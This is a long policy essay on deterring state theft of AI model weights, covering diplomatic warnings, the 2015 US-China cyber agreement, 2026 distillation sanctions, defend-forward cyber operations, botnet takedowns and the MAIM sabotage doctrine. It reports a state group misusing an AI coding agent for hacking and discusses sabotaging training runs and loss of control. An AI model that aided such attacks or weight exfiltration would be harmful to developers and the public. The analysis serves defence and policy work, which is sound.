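Identifying the attacker reveals nothing to the other government while the finding stays secret. The risk begins when an ambassador or senior adviser privately warns that government that the United States knows about the plan. A vague warning protects the source but is easy to dismiss. If the warning names the hacking unit or the server, the other government can work out which of its communications the NSA is reading. That government might also tell the hacker to use the login immediately, so the company should disable it before the diplomat gives the warning.

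The other government will almost certainly deny everything. A private denial does little harm, because that government can still cancel the operation without embarrassment. But it leaves American officials unsure whether the warning worked, and they have to decide whether to go public.

A public accusation can bring in allies and damage the accused country's reputation, but people will ask for proof. Indictments reveal the most, since they name individuals and describe their methods. Accusing a company of distillation is easier, because AI developers can publish evidence from their own customer accounts without exposing a spy or an intercept. A planned theft of weights may leave no such evidence. An accused government that has publicly denied a plan will also find it harder to punish the hackers or promise to stop, since either would look like a confession.

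Officials can then threaten a penalty, such as freezing the assets of companies that would benefit from the theft. They needn't reveal much more of what they know to do this. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that the US government bases sanctions on evidence it doesn't publish, often including classified intelligence. If the accused government still denies the plan, the United States has to carry out its threat or lose credibility.

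A threat works best alongside an offer. The United States could drop planned sanctions, share research on controlling dangerous models, or match the other government's promise not to steal trade secrets. A mutual promise is useful because neither side has to admit to past theft, and a government that already denies stealing trade secrets would find it hard to object.

Finally, each side has to check whether the other keeps its word. The evidence will come partly from the developer's security logs and partly from the intelligence sources that uncovered the original plan. Every accusation of cheating may therefore expose those sources again, and another denial would leave the dispute roughly as unresolved as before.

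### The 2015 agreement on commercial theft

The best-documented case of diplomatic pressure working, at least for a time, is the agreement Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced on September 25, 2015. In the preceding years, American companies had complained that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs, prices and negotiating plans and passing them to Chinese competitors.

The pressure built up over more than two years. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant publicly traced a long series of thefts to a unit of the Chinese military. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five officers from that unit for hacking five American companies and a labour union. China denied the charges and suspended a cybersecurity working group with the United States. The officers never stood trial, but the indictment showed that American investigators could identify individual hackers.

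Obama added an economic threat in April 2015 with an executive order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of hackers who stole trade secrets and of foreign companies that knowingly used the stolen secrets. On August 30, less than four weeks before Xi's state visit, The Washington Post reported that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for several days of talks in September, and the two governments settled on the text of their agreement before the visit ended.

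The United States and China each promised that its government would not "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline. The agreement did not provide for inspectors or penalties. China could agree to it without admitting to any past theft, and the United States did not have to stop anything it acknowledged doing.

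In June 2016, FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant, published a count of 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it believed were based in China. Of these break-ins, 182 were on networks in the United States. The number of active break-ins fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

Much of this very large fall came before the agreement. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. The 2014 indictment may have caused some of it, in which case the pressure worked before China had promised anything. Xi was also reorganising the military and pursuing corrupt officials at the time, and FireEye thought this had probably reduced the hacking that officers did on the side for private profit.

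The decline may also have been smaller than it appeared. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so a move to quieter methods would have looked like a drop in hacking. This explanation has some support, because China later relied more on its civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were generally more careful than the military's. Other hackers may have turned to countries that had no agreement with China.

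Some hacking attempts continued throughout. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to China had tried to break into seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies, beginning the day after the agreement was announced. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits, although he thought the agreement had reduced hacking at first. The US Trade Representative reported continuing theft that month. In December prosecutors charged two men linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long hacking campaign against firms that run other companies' computer systems, and American officials called the campaign a violation of the agreement.

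The most plausible reading is that American pressure from 2013 to 2015, helped by changes inside China, reduced theft for perhaps one to three years. A similar reduction would be useful for AI, since model weights lose value over time. The threat of penalties also seems to have mattered. By 2018 the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less reason to expect that restraint would spare it American penalties.

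### Whether such a promise would protect model weights

The 2015 promise covered theft for commercial advantage but not espionage for national security. Earlier that year, the US government had discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken personal data on more than 21 million people from its personnel agency. The agreement did not address thefts of that kind, which American intelligence agencies regard as ordinary spying.

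Model weights have both national security and commercial uses. An intelligence service could use a stolen model to find flaws in foreign software, and a Chinese AI company could sell access to the same model. If the United States accused China of breaking the 2015 promise, it would have to show that the Chinese government meant to help the company, and China could answer that the theft was for national security.

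Proving who a theft was meant to benefit is difficult even when investigators have the thief and his files. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was charged in 2024 with stealing the company's AI secrets while working with two Chinese firms. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of trade-secret theft and economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. According to AP's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026), the judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison.

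Under a better agreement, each government would promise not to copy the unpublished weights of the other country's AI models for any purpose, or knowingly help anyone else to do so. But this would bind American spies too. The NSA presumably wants to know what China's best models can do, and the United States has always refused to give up espionage for national security. It would have to decide whether protecting its own models is worth losing the chance to steal China's.

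A promise also protects model weights less well than ordinary trade secrets. If hackers cut their thefts from ten companies a year to one, nine companies are better off. With weights, one successful theft may be all the attacker needs. If each attempt on a frontier model has a 30% chance of succeeding, cutting the number of attempts from ten to five only lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 97% to 83%.

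Officials also could not judge an agreement on model weights by counting monthly intrusions. One theft could do the damage before any trend appeared, and a careful thief would leave no obvious trace. Such an agreement would therefore be most useful for deterring a government that has other things to lose, and much less useful as evidence that the weights are safe.

### American pressure in 2026

Most American pressure over AI has concerned distillation, which requires only a model's answers. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each described large distillation campaigns against their models. Anthropic said Chinese developers had generated 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

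The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy responded on April 23 with a memorandum, NSTM-4, in which its director, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of "industrial-scale" distillation. He promised that the government would share information with AI companies, help them coordinate with one another, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold the culprits accountable. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the matter in their host countries and sent a formal complaint to Beijing.

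Uren doubted that any of this would stop the campaigns. He wrote that the promised measures resembled those the United States had used during 20 years of Chinese intellectual-property theft, and that the memorandum didn't mention chip restrictions, which he considered the government's most effective tool. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a follow-up memo by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, likewise called for specific penalties and for policy that links distillation to chip access.

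Congress had started work on specific penalties. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) on April 15. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved an amended version a week later, according to the think tank CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). As introduced, the bill would give the State Department 180 days to identify the foreign companies responsible and any government agencies that had helped them, and the department would publish the attackers' names. Within 210 days, officials would also vote on whether to add companies that continued the attacks to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them.

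The president could also freeze the companies' assets, but wouldn't have to. Just Security sees this discretion as the bill's main strength, because the president can delay sanctions or withhold them in return for better behaviour. But China may doubt that he would use the power, particularly as sanctions would hurt some American firms. Just Security points to cloud providers with Chinese customers and companies whose products use Chinese open-weight models.

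The bill may also fail to cover the theft of weights. Its opening statement mentions weights, but its definition of a "model extraction attack" refers to "querying" a model to build or improve another one. A thief who copies the file from a server and runs it hasn't queried the developer's model and may not be building a new one. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that covers unauthorised copying of weights for any purpose.

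#### From the July threats to the November chip rule

American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. According to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Khaleej Times, the Americans warned that some of it could amount to theft. The Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments.

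Later that month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the administration would investigate whether Chinese models had been distilled from American ones and could impose sanctions if they had. He repeated the threat on July 22, saying that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). In September three US agencies publicly named six Chinese companies.

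Talks continued despite the accusations. After Trump met Xi in September, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The US said both sides had agreed to the dialogue's name. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). The different names suggest that the two governments may not yet agree on what the talks are about. Neither side has announced a promise not to steal weights, but an incident channel would still give American officials a quick way to deliver a private warning.

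The State Department imposed the first sanctions on October 19, over stolen documents. It used a 2023 law against trade secret theft to penalise Linwei Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, along with the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates. *Sanctions Update* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, says the United States had used that law only once before, and never against Chinese entities. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan and said nobody had contacted it beforehand, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

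This is the closest of the 2026 cases to a theft of weights, because an insider took the developer's files. The sanctions came nearly three years after Ding resigned from Google in December 2023, and by then stolen weights would probably have lost most of their value. A penalty that late may still discourage others, but it does nothing about the theft it punishes.

In November the Commerce Department began requiring licences when Chinese companies use large amounts of advanced American computing power in foreign datacenters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the rule could delay the Chinese developer Z.AI's next flagship model into 2027. Another developer, Moonshot AI, expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas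 computing power.

The threat of such a loss could be a strong reason not to steal. The threat is much weaker once the United States has imposed the loss anyway, unless officials make clear that restraint would bring some relief. Chip limits can even make theft more attractive, since a thief avoids the cost of training, though a country with few chips will still struggle to run a stolen model for many users.

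So far there is little sign that diplomacy has changed the Chinese government's policy. Companies may be more cautious, since some Chinese developers have asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection for training. One of The Business Times' sources also blamed Z.AI's delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. If so, the American companies' own defences have had at least as much effect as their government's complaints.

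### China's denials and interests

China rejects the American accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the April claims "pure slander", and its commerce ministry said after the October sanctions that it would take "necessary measures". *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who credit Chinese progress to innovation, talent and a large market. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor in that progress, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. These claims are partly compatible with the American ones, because a developer can distil another company's model and also do good research.

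China is also beginning to treat its own models as targets for foreign theft. In meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in mid-2026, Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. They also discussed making any theft or leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, one source told Reuters (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times). It wasn't clear when, or whether, the rules would take effect.

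In October China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson report that the draft could also restrict foreign use of language models deemed "world-leading". Since then, Alibaba has released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights, and Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the hacking abilities of new models.

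A week after the American sanctions, the ministry also published draft rules on trade secrets. Steptoe says the rules would let China bar foreign companies from investing or trading there if those companies stole secrets in a way that threatened its national interests. The penalties could end if a company stopped the theft or paid compensation. The timing makes the draft look like retaliation, but it also closely resembles what the United States wants, which is an official finding of theft followed by a penalty that can be lifted if behaviour improves.

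These plans give China a reason to want a mutual promise not to steal weights. It may have lacked that reason in 2015, but it now has leading models that American intelligence services are capable of stealing. The incentive is still uneven, because China publishes the weights of many of its best models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance openness against control. If China keeps its next generation of models closed, the promise would become more valuable to it.

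American diplomats could also appeal to China's fear of accidents. A thief could lose control of a stolen model, as in Wasil and colleagues' scenario. Xi ended a speech in July 2026 by calling for better measures against loss of control as AI advances, so his officials might take seriously a warning that a specific model is dangerous to whoever runs it. But they might also suspect that the warning is a trick to protect an American lead, especially if the developer plans to sell the model a few months later.

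### How security can make an agreement easier to check

Strong security could protect models when diplomacy fails, and could also make agreements easier to verify. If the United States and China agreed to lock away their most dangerous models until researchers knew how to control them, each would want to know that the other was complying. Even an honest government couldn't say how many copies of a model existed if hundreds of employees were able to make them. If it kept the weights in two or three isolated datacenters, inspectors would have only those sites to visit, and might be able to check the outgoing connections and equipment without reading the weights.

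Theft also adds parties that any agreement would need to include. Going from two holders of a model to five raises the number of relationships between them from one to ten, and some holders may be criminal groups that won't negotiate. The United States would have little reason to rely on a Chinese promise of restraint if it expected a third country to steal the model from a badly guarded Chinese datacenter, and China could make the same complaint about American developers.

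Good security also makes a promise not to steal model weights easier to keep, because a government gives up less by renouncing a theft that would probably fail. If the weights leak anyway, good access records leave fewer possible explanations, and the developer may not need secret intelligence to show how the leak happened.

The weakness of this argument is that inspectors can check the declared sites but can't prove that no other copy exists. A terabyte of model weights fits on a pocket-sized drive. Rules on buildings and computing power might expose a large secret operation, which would need many chips and a lot of electricity, but not a copy stored for later use.

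Security measures can also make inspection harder. The SL5 draft calls for shielded rooms, escorts and as few visitors as possible, rules meant to keep out people like foreign inspectors. Even a list of sites would help a thief find targets, so a government is unlikely to share one until it believes its datacenters could survive an attack by the country receiving it.

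## Disrupting the attacker first

Diplomacy leaves the government behind an attack to decide whether to stop. Disruption instead deprives attackers of the servers they work from, the hijacked devices that hide them and the software they use to break in. The US military calls this "defending forward". It can stop an attack when diplomacy fails, but usually only temporarily.

### What "defend forward" means

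The phrase comes from the summary of the US Department of Defense's cyber strategy (2018), which commits the military to "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", including activity that falls short of armed conflict. War on the Rocks' *Defending Forward* notes that this went well beyond the previous strategy, from 2015, which only required the forces to "be prepared" to defend the country.

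The summary never defines the term, as an analysis in Lawfare noted, and the full strategy is classified. The accompanying fact sheet comes closest to a definition with "confronting threats before they reach U.S. networks", a phrase quoted in another Lawfare article. In practice, American operators work on foreign networks. These may be the attacker's own or belong to people in other countries whose computers the attacker has rented or hijacked.

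Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, carries out the doctrine through what it calls persistent engagement. DefenseScoop describes this as challenging adversaries' activities every day. The military does this even in peacetime, without waiting for a major attack. The idea is that hackers who constantly have to replace their servers and tools have less time to break into anything.

"Hunt forward" missions are gentler because they don't attack anyone. A Cyber Command team travels to a partner country at its government's invitation and searches that country's networks for foreign hackers. The team helps the host remove what it finds and brings back descriptions of the hackers' tools so that American companies can recognise them. General Timothy Haugh, then head of Cyber Command, told Congress in 2024 that his teams had carried out 22 of these missions in 17 countries the year before. These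 missions could help an AI developer only if the attacker reuses tools from earlier operations instead of building new ones for the theft.

The Department of Defense's *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary* (2023) keeps all of this and adds some limits. It says the department lacks the authority to use military forces to defend private companies against cyberattacks unless the president orders it or several conditions are met: another agency, such as the FBI, asks for help, the company invites the military in, and the work is coordinated with the responsible authorities. The department also says it won't prepare to defend every private network.

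It does promise to disrupt foreign threats to critical infrastructure, but AI developers may not fall into that category. The US government's 2024 list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors has no separate entry for AI. A developer that supplies the Pentagon might count as part of the defence industry, which is on the list. A presidential order would settle whether AI developers are covered.

The doctrine has changed less under President Trump than the language around it. In March 2026 the White House (2026) published a national strategy that promises to use "the full suite of U.S. government defensive and offensive cyber operations". Lawfare found that the wording was far more aggressive than before but the policy was much the same, and Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) says each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier policy. The Pentagon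 has also been working on a replacement for its 2023 strategy. Officials previewed a plan with more emphasis on offensive operations, AI and ties to industry, according to DiMolfetta's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026). It isn't publicly clear whether the Pentagon has issued the new strategy.

### Who can order an operation

Congress gave the doctrine a firmer legal basis in the 2019 defence authorization act. Section 1642 allows the president and the defence secretary to authorise Cyber Command to take "appropriate and proportional" action abroad if they determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the US government or people. Another section treats secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity, so they do not need the formal presidential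 finding required for a covert CIA operation.

The theft of model weights fits this law imperfectly. A planned theft from one company isn't obviously a campaign of attacks, although officials could treat it as part of China's long record of hacking American firms. To act against a country that section 1642 doesn't name, they would have to rely on the president's general powers as commander in chief.

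How quickly the military can act depends on who has to approve the operation. A 2012 directive required the president to approve operations with significant effects abroad, after other agencies had given their views. Buchanan, a Georgetown University scholar, wrote in 2018 that the Trump administration was eager to show it was loosening such restrictions. NSPM-13, the classified memorandum that replaced the directive, lets the president delegate decisions on particular missions to the defence secretary.

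Delegation saves time only if the president has approved the mission beforehand. In September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Cyber Command and three intelligence agencies to prioritise protecting elections, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth Issues Memo to Counter Foreign Threats to Elections*. No comparable public order exists to disrupt hackers who target AI developers. If there is no classified order either, officials would have to seek approval after a warning arrived.

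Politics can also delay or prevent these operations. In February 2025 the news site The Record reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Cyber Command to stop planning operations against Russia, while the administration was negotiating over Ukraine. The Pentagon denied it, but Representative Don Bacon later said there had been a one-day pause. An administration might likewise hesitate to approve an operation against Chinese hackers during delicate talks with Beijing.

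Inside the United States, disruption is a job for the police and the courts. Foreign hackers often route their traffic through American homes and offices, where it looks less suspicious and where intelligence agencies face tighter limits on surveillance. Since December 2016, a federal rule has let a single judge authorise the FBI to enter hacked computers remotely when the computers are in five or more judicial districts. This lets the FBI delete the hackers' software from thousands of devices under one warrant.

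#### Hiring private hackers

In August 2026 Trump opened some of this work to companies. Mondaq's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Private-Sector Offensive Cyber Operations Against Transnational Criminal Organizations* (2026) describes how vetted American firms can sign contracts with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security to spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their systems. The government must approve each operation and keeps control of it. Hacking victims can also give threat information to a vetted firm, which can then propose an operation.

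An AI developer that learned of a criminal gang's plan to steal its weights could therefore ask a vetted firm to act. It couldn't do so against an intelligence service, because the programme excludes state-directed hackers (Stanciuc, 2026, *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations*). Criminals and state-directed hackers can be hard to tell apart when a state hires contractors who also work for themselves. A firm trying to disrupt a gang might find that it had attacked a foreign government's operation. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports warnings about both escalation and attribution.

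Civilian agencies have adopted some of the same language. In October CISA promised to replace "passive defense" with an "aggressive, anticipatory" approach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out 'Aggressive, Anticipatory' Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). CISA mostly plans to detect intruders sooner and evict them from American networks, which would help American developers but wouldn't disrupt attackers abroad.

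### From a suspicious server to a disrupted attack

An operation starts with a lead, such as the address of a server in an intercepted message. Analysts work out which other machines the server communicates with, who rents them and which ones belong to people who don't know they have been hacked. The developer's records can help, because the attacker may have used the same machines to test the developer's defences months earlier.

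Officials then have to choose between watching and acting. As long as the attacker suspects nothing, analysts can learn who else he is targeting, what tools he has and sometimes who gives him orders. Once operators shut down his server, analysts can no longer watch him there, and he will be more careful with the next one. Waiting is often the better choice in ordinary espionage cases, but it is much riskier with model weights, because one successful transfer is enough to steal the model. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to quietly close the way in while analysts keep watching, though even then the attacker may realize that someone has found him.

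If the server is in a friendly country, the government planning the operation should talk to that country's government first. The scholar Max Smeets describes how American operators deleted Islamic State propaganda from a server in Germany without first asking for German consent, which greatly frustrated the German government. Governments also disagree about the law. France holds that hacking into systems on French territory can violate its sovereignty, while Britain has said that international law contains no such specific rule. Asking permission takes time and reveals the operation to more people, so allies would do better to agree on a procedure before a crisis.

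The mildest form of disruption is to ask the hosting company to switch off the attacker's server. Operators can also cut the attacker off from devices he has hijacked, delete his software from them or, at the extreme, disable his own computers. Another option is to publish his tools. Since 2018, Cyber Command has posted samples of foreign malware so that security companies can study them and update their products. This can protect many targets at once without breaking into any computers, though it also shows the attacker which tools he has to replace.

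Afterwards, analysts watch for signs of recovery. They can track how many hijacked devices come back under the attacker's control, how soon new servers appear and whether the developer sees new attempts to log in. No visible activity is the hardest result to interpret, because the attacker may have given up or moved to a network that nobody is watching.

All of these methods target computers, so they clearly suit only the 15 network intrusions among RAND's 38 attack vectors. Disruption can't stop an employee from carrying a model out on a drive, which is a serious gap if the thief has an insider's help, as in the scenario Wasil and colleagues describe. If a saboteur has tampered with a chip, operators may be able to block the server that sends it commands, but the chip would remain in the datacenter and could receive commands from another server.

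### What past operations achieved

The first well-known case came during the US congressional elections of November 2018. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, had flooded American social media with fake accounts before the 2016 election. According to The Washington Post, Cyber Command cut off the company's internet access on election day and for about a day afterwards, while officials counted the votes. Trump later confirmed he had approved the operation.

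The operation seems to have done what its planners wanted, since they needed the company out of action for only a few days, but it didn't put the company out of business. In March 2020 Facebook and Twitter removed a network of fake accounts that people in Ghana and Nigeria were running on behalf of individuals linked to the company. The Russians had moved some of the work to countries where Americans were less likely to look.

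TrickBot was a tougher target. Russian-speaking criminals controlled this botnet, a network of at least a million hijacked computers, and officials feared that ransomware spread through it could disrupt the 2020 election. In September and October of that year, Cyber Command sent the infected computers false instructions that cut many of them off from the criminals' servers. Microsoft separately got a court order against servers in the United States and persuaded hosting companies elsewhere to help. On October 20, it announced that it had eliminated 94% of the botnet's critical infrastructure, including almost all the replacement servers the criminals had added.

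Eight days later, US agencies warned hospitals of an imminent wave of ransomware attacks and named TrickBot among the tools involved. By mid-2021, the security company Check Point ranked it as the most common malware it saw. The criminals finally shut it down in early 2022. Even a joint effort by the US military and one of the world's largest software companies had therefore disrupted TrickBot for only weeks or months, although that period included the election.

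The case closest to a theft of model weights concerns Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that had broken into American power, water and communications companies. It hid behind the KV botnet, made up largely of old Cisco and Netgear routers in American homes and small offices. In December 2023 the FBI used court warrants to delete the botnet's software from hundreds of routers and block them from reconnecting to it. But restarting a router undid the block and left the router open to infection again.

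Volt Typhoon's operators tried to rebuild the botnet within days, and the network company Lumen helped stop them by blocking their servers. In November 2024 another company, SecurityScorecard, reported that the group had been assembling a similar network from outdated routers since about September. That suggests the botnet was out of use for roughly nine months, though the group may have kept working through others.

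The FBI did better in September 2024 against Raptor Train, a botnet that Uren says had more than 60,000 devices at its peak. US officials linked it to a Beijing cybersecurity company, Integrity Technology Group. When the FBI took control of the botnet, its operators tried to move it to new servers and flooded the bureau's systems with traffic. Christopher Wray, the FBI's director at the time, said the bureau found the new servers within hours and the operators abandoned the botnet. The FBI evidently achieves more when it keeps countering operators' attempts to recover than when it cleans up once and leaves.

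In April 2026, allied agencies warned of a "major shift" by Chinese hackers to such networks and said that outside companies manage some of them. The hackers use the networks at every stage, from scouting a target to stealing the data. Uren thinks this reliance also gives governments an opening, because hackers must constantly maintain and renew their botnets. He calls the American record of takedowns "half decent" and wants many more.

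### Whether disruption deters, delays or provokes

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, the leading supporters of persistent engagement, argue in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022) that a state does better by continually closing off its rivals' opportunities than by trying to frighten them into stopping. They think the logic of nuclear deterrence doesn't suit cyberspace, where rivals are in constant contact and can gain a great deal from many small intrusions without starting a war. By their standard, an operation succeeds if the attackers achieve less than they otherwise would, even if they never stop trying.

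The cases above mostly fit this view, since each one delayed the attacker, but there is little sign of deterrence. The Pentagon concluded in 2023 that cyber capabilities have little deterrent effect when a country holds them in reserve or uses them in isolation, and that they work best together with other kinds of pressure. Volt Typhoon went back to building botnets after the United States had spent a decade exposing and indicting Chinese hackers.

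Critics can also point out that operators who were supposed to meet threats at their source missed the SolarWinds intrusion. In December 2020, two years after the strategy came out, the security company FireEye discovered that Russian intelligence had been inside several US government departments for months, after getting in through an update to SolarWinds software. A supporter would answer that no doctrine stops everything and that the successes are secret. That may be true, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from calculating a success rate.

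The evidence on escalation is more reassuring. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that they had not been escalatory. In survey experiments published the same year, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found Americans less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage. Russia didn't visibly retaliate for the 2018 operation, and China's known response to the botnet takedowns was to build more botnets.

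These findings may not carry over to a crisis. Valeriano and Jensen themselves opposed the 2018 strategy, partly because they thought a more offensive posture would make other countries more afraid. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argued in 2020 that cyber operations can relieve tension in quiet times, by giving states an alternative to violence, but can still be dangerous when war seems close. A government that expects an attack may interpret an intrusion as the start of one. Nearly all the evidence comes from fairly quiet times, so it is a poor guide to how China would respond if both countries believed that a single AI model could determine which of them gained the advantage.

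### Protecting an AI developer

No government is publicly known to have defended forward on behalf of an AI developer. Wasil and colleagues propose the measure without citing an example. Cyber Command keeps most of its operations secret, so one might have happened without its results becoming public.

In the nearest public case, a company acted alone. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had stopped a Chinese state-sponsored group from using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* reports that Claude Code did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that a handful of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic could watch the hackers because they were using its service, and it cut them off without entering anyone else's network. That wouldn't work against hackers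 who run an open-weight model on their own machines. Attackers may also recover faster than they did in the older cases if AI agents can find and hijack new devices more quickly than people did.

To act before the theft, a government needs a warning detailed enough to find the right computers, and a way into them. Getting into a well-run foreign network can take weeks or months, so if the warning comes a few days ahead, operators can usually act only against groups they already follow. This is the best argument for persistent engagement in the AI case. Cyber Command would have to be watching the groups most likely to steal weights long before a developer noticed anything wrong.

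If computing needs keep halving every eight months, a one-month delay reduces the computing a rival would need to train an equivalent model by about 8%. A nine-month delay, the apparent gap in the KV botnet's case, reduces it by a little over half. The longer delay would substantially reduce the value of the theft, but only if the attacker had no other network to work from, which is doubtful because several Chinese groups share many such networks. Even a month is useful if the developer uses it to move stray copies of the weights and cut off access that people don't need.

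Disabling the attacker's server can expose the source of the warning, just as naming the server in a diplomatic message can. Exposure is less likely if the server is part of a botnet that several groups share. When the FBI takes down a network that a dozen groups use, each group can suppose that another was careless, but the agencies can no longer use that network to monitor any of them.

The target may also misunderstand the operation. Stolen weights are useful only with a large number of AI chips, so the servers meant to receive them could well belong to a Chinese AI company or a state laboratory. The Chinese government would see an operation that disabled those servers as an attack on the country's AI programme. Even an operation that disabled only hacking tools could cause alarm if investigators found that the Americans also had access to machines used for training, because they could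 use that access to ruin a training run.

Officials can lower this risk by staying away from AI datacenters and acting only against hijacked devices and rented servers, preferably outside China. They can also tell the Chinese government privately what they have done and why. This gives up some secrecy, and Chinese officials may be too suspicious to believe the explanation, but it is better than leaving them to guess how far the operation goes.

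### The argument that rivals will sabotage each other's AI

Some strategists expect states to attack each other's AI projects. The best-known case for this is *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

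The argument begins with a state that is close to building AI far better than humans at almost everything. Its rivals have reason to fear that the state will lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or that it will keep control and may be able to dominate everyone else. The rivals will therefore disable the project before either can happen.

A state could begin by spying on the developer, then have insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or the weights so that the finished model performs poorly. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the developer might never notice the sabotage. If that failed, the state could openly attack the datacenter's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also think a developer couldn't prevent all this. Putting a datacenter underground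 would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be exposed to insiders and hackers.

If every state knows this, the argument goes, none will make an open bid for dominance, because it would expect to lose the project before finishing it. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the superpowers are already in this situation. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear in advance what they would attack and in what order, build datacenters far from cities, and let each other see some of what happens inside them. They also want states to get better at cyberattacks on AI projects, so that nobody has to resort to missiles.

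MAIM goes well beyond defending forward, because it involves attacking a laboratory for what its model might do later. In the operations described above, the United States attacked hacking networks, a troll farm and criminal malware that it could say were already doing harm. The two approaches are still hard to tell apart in practice, because they require much the same skills and the victim sees only that someone has broken in.

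Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Mutual assured destruction threatens a country with ruin if it attacks, whereas MAIM calls for a first strike against a country that hasn't attacked anyone. That is closer to bombing a nuclear reactor under construction. Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the analogy soon after the paper appeared, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work.

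A state may find it hard to know when to strike. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but AI research advances in small steps, many of them inside a company's own network. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has called this an observability problem, because a state may miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, have replied to such critics that deterrence can work without perfect information. Nuclear rivals often misjudged each other and still avoided war, but they had early-warning systems and years of negotiation to help them. Nothing similar exists yet for AI.

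The effects of sabotage may also be temporary. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. It is thought to have destroyed about a thousand machines, but Iran replaced them and later enriched more uranium than before. An AI developer with backup copies of its weights might recover from a corrupted training run in weeks. A state that wanted to hold a rival back for years would have to keep attacking, and the chance of discovery would grow with each attack.

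MAIM is more convincing as a warning than as a plan for stability. States have strong reasons to interfere with a rival's most advanced AI, and weak security at AI developers makes it easy. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on projects at most AI companies. It is much less certain that mutual fear of sabotage would hold anyone back.

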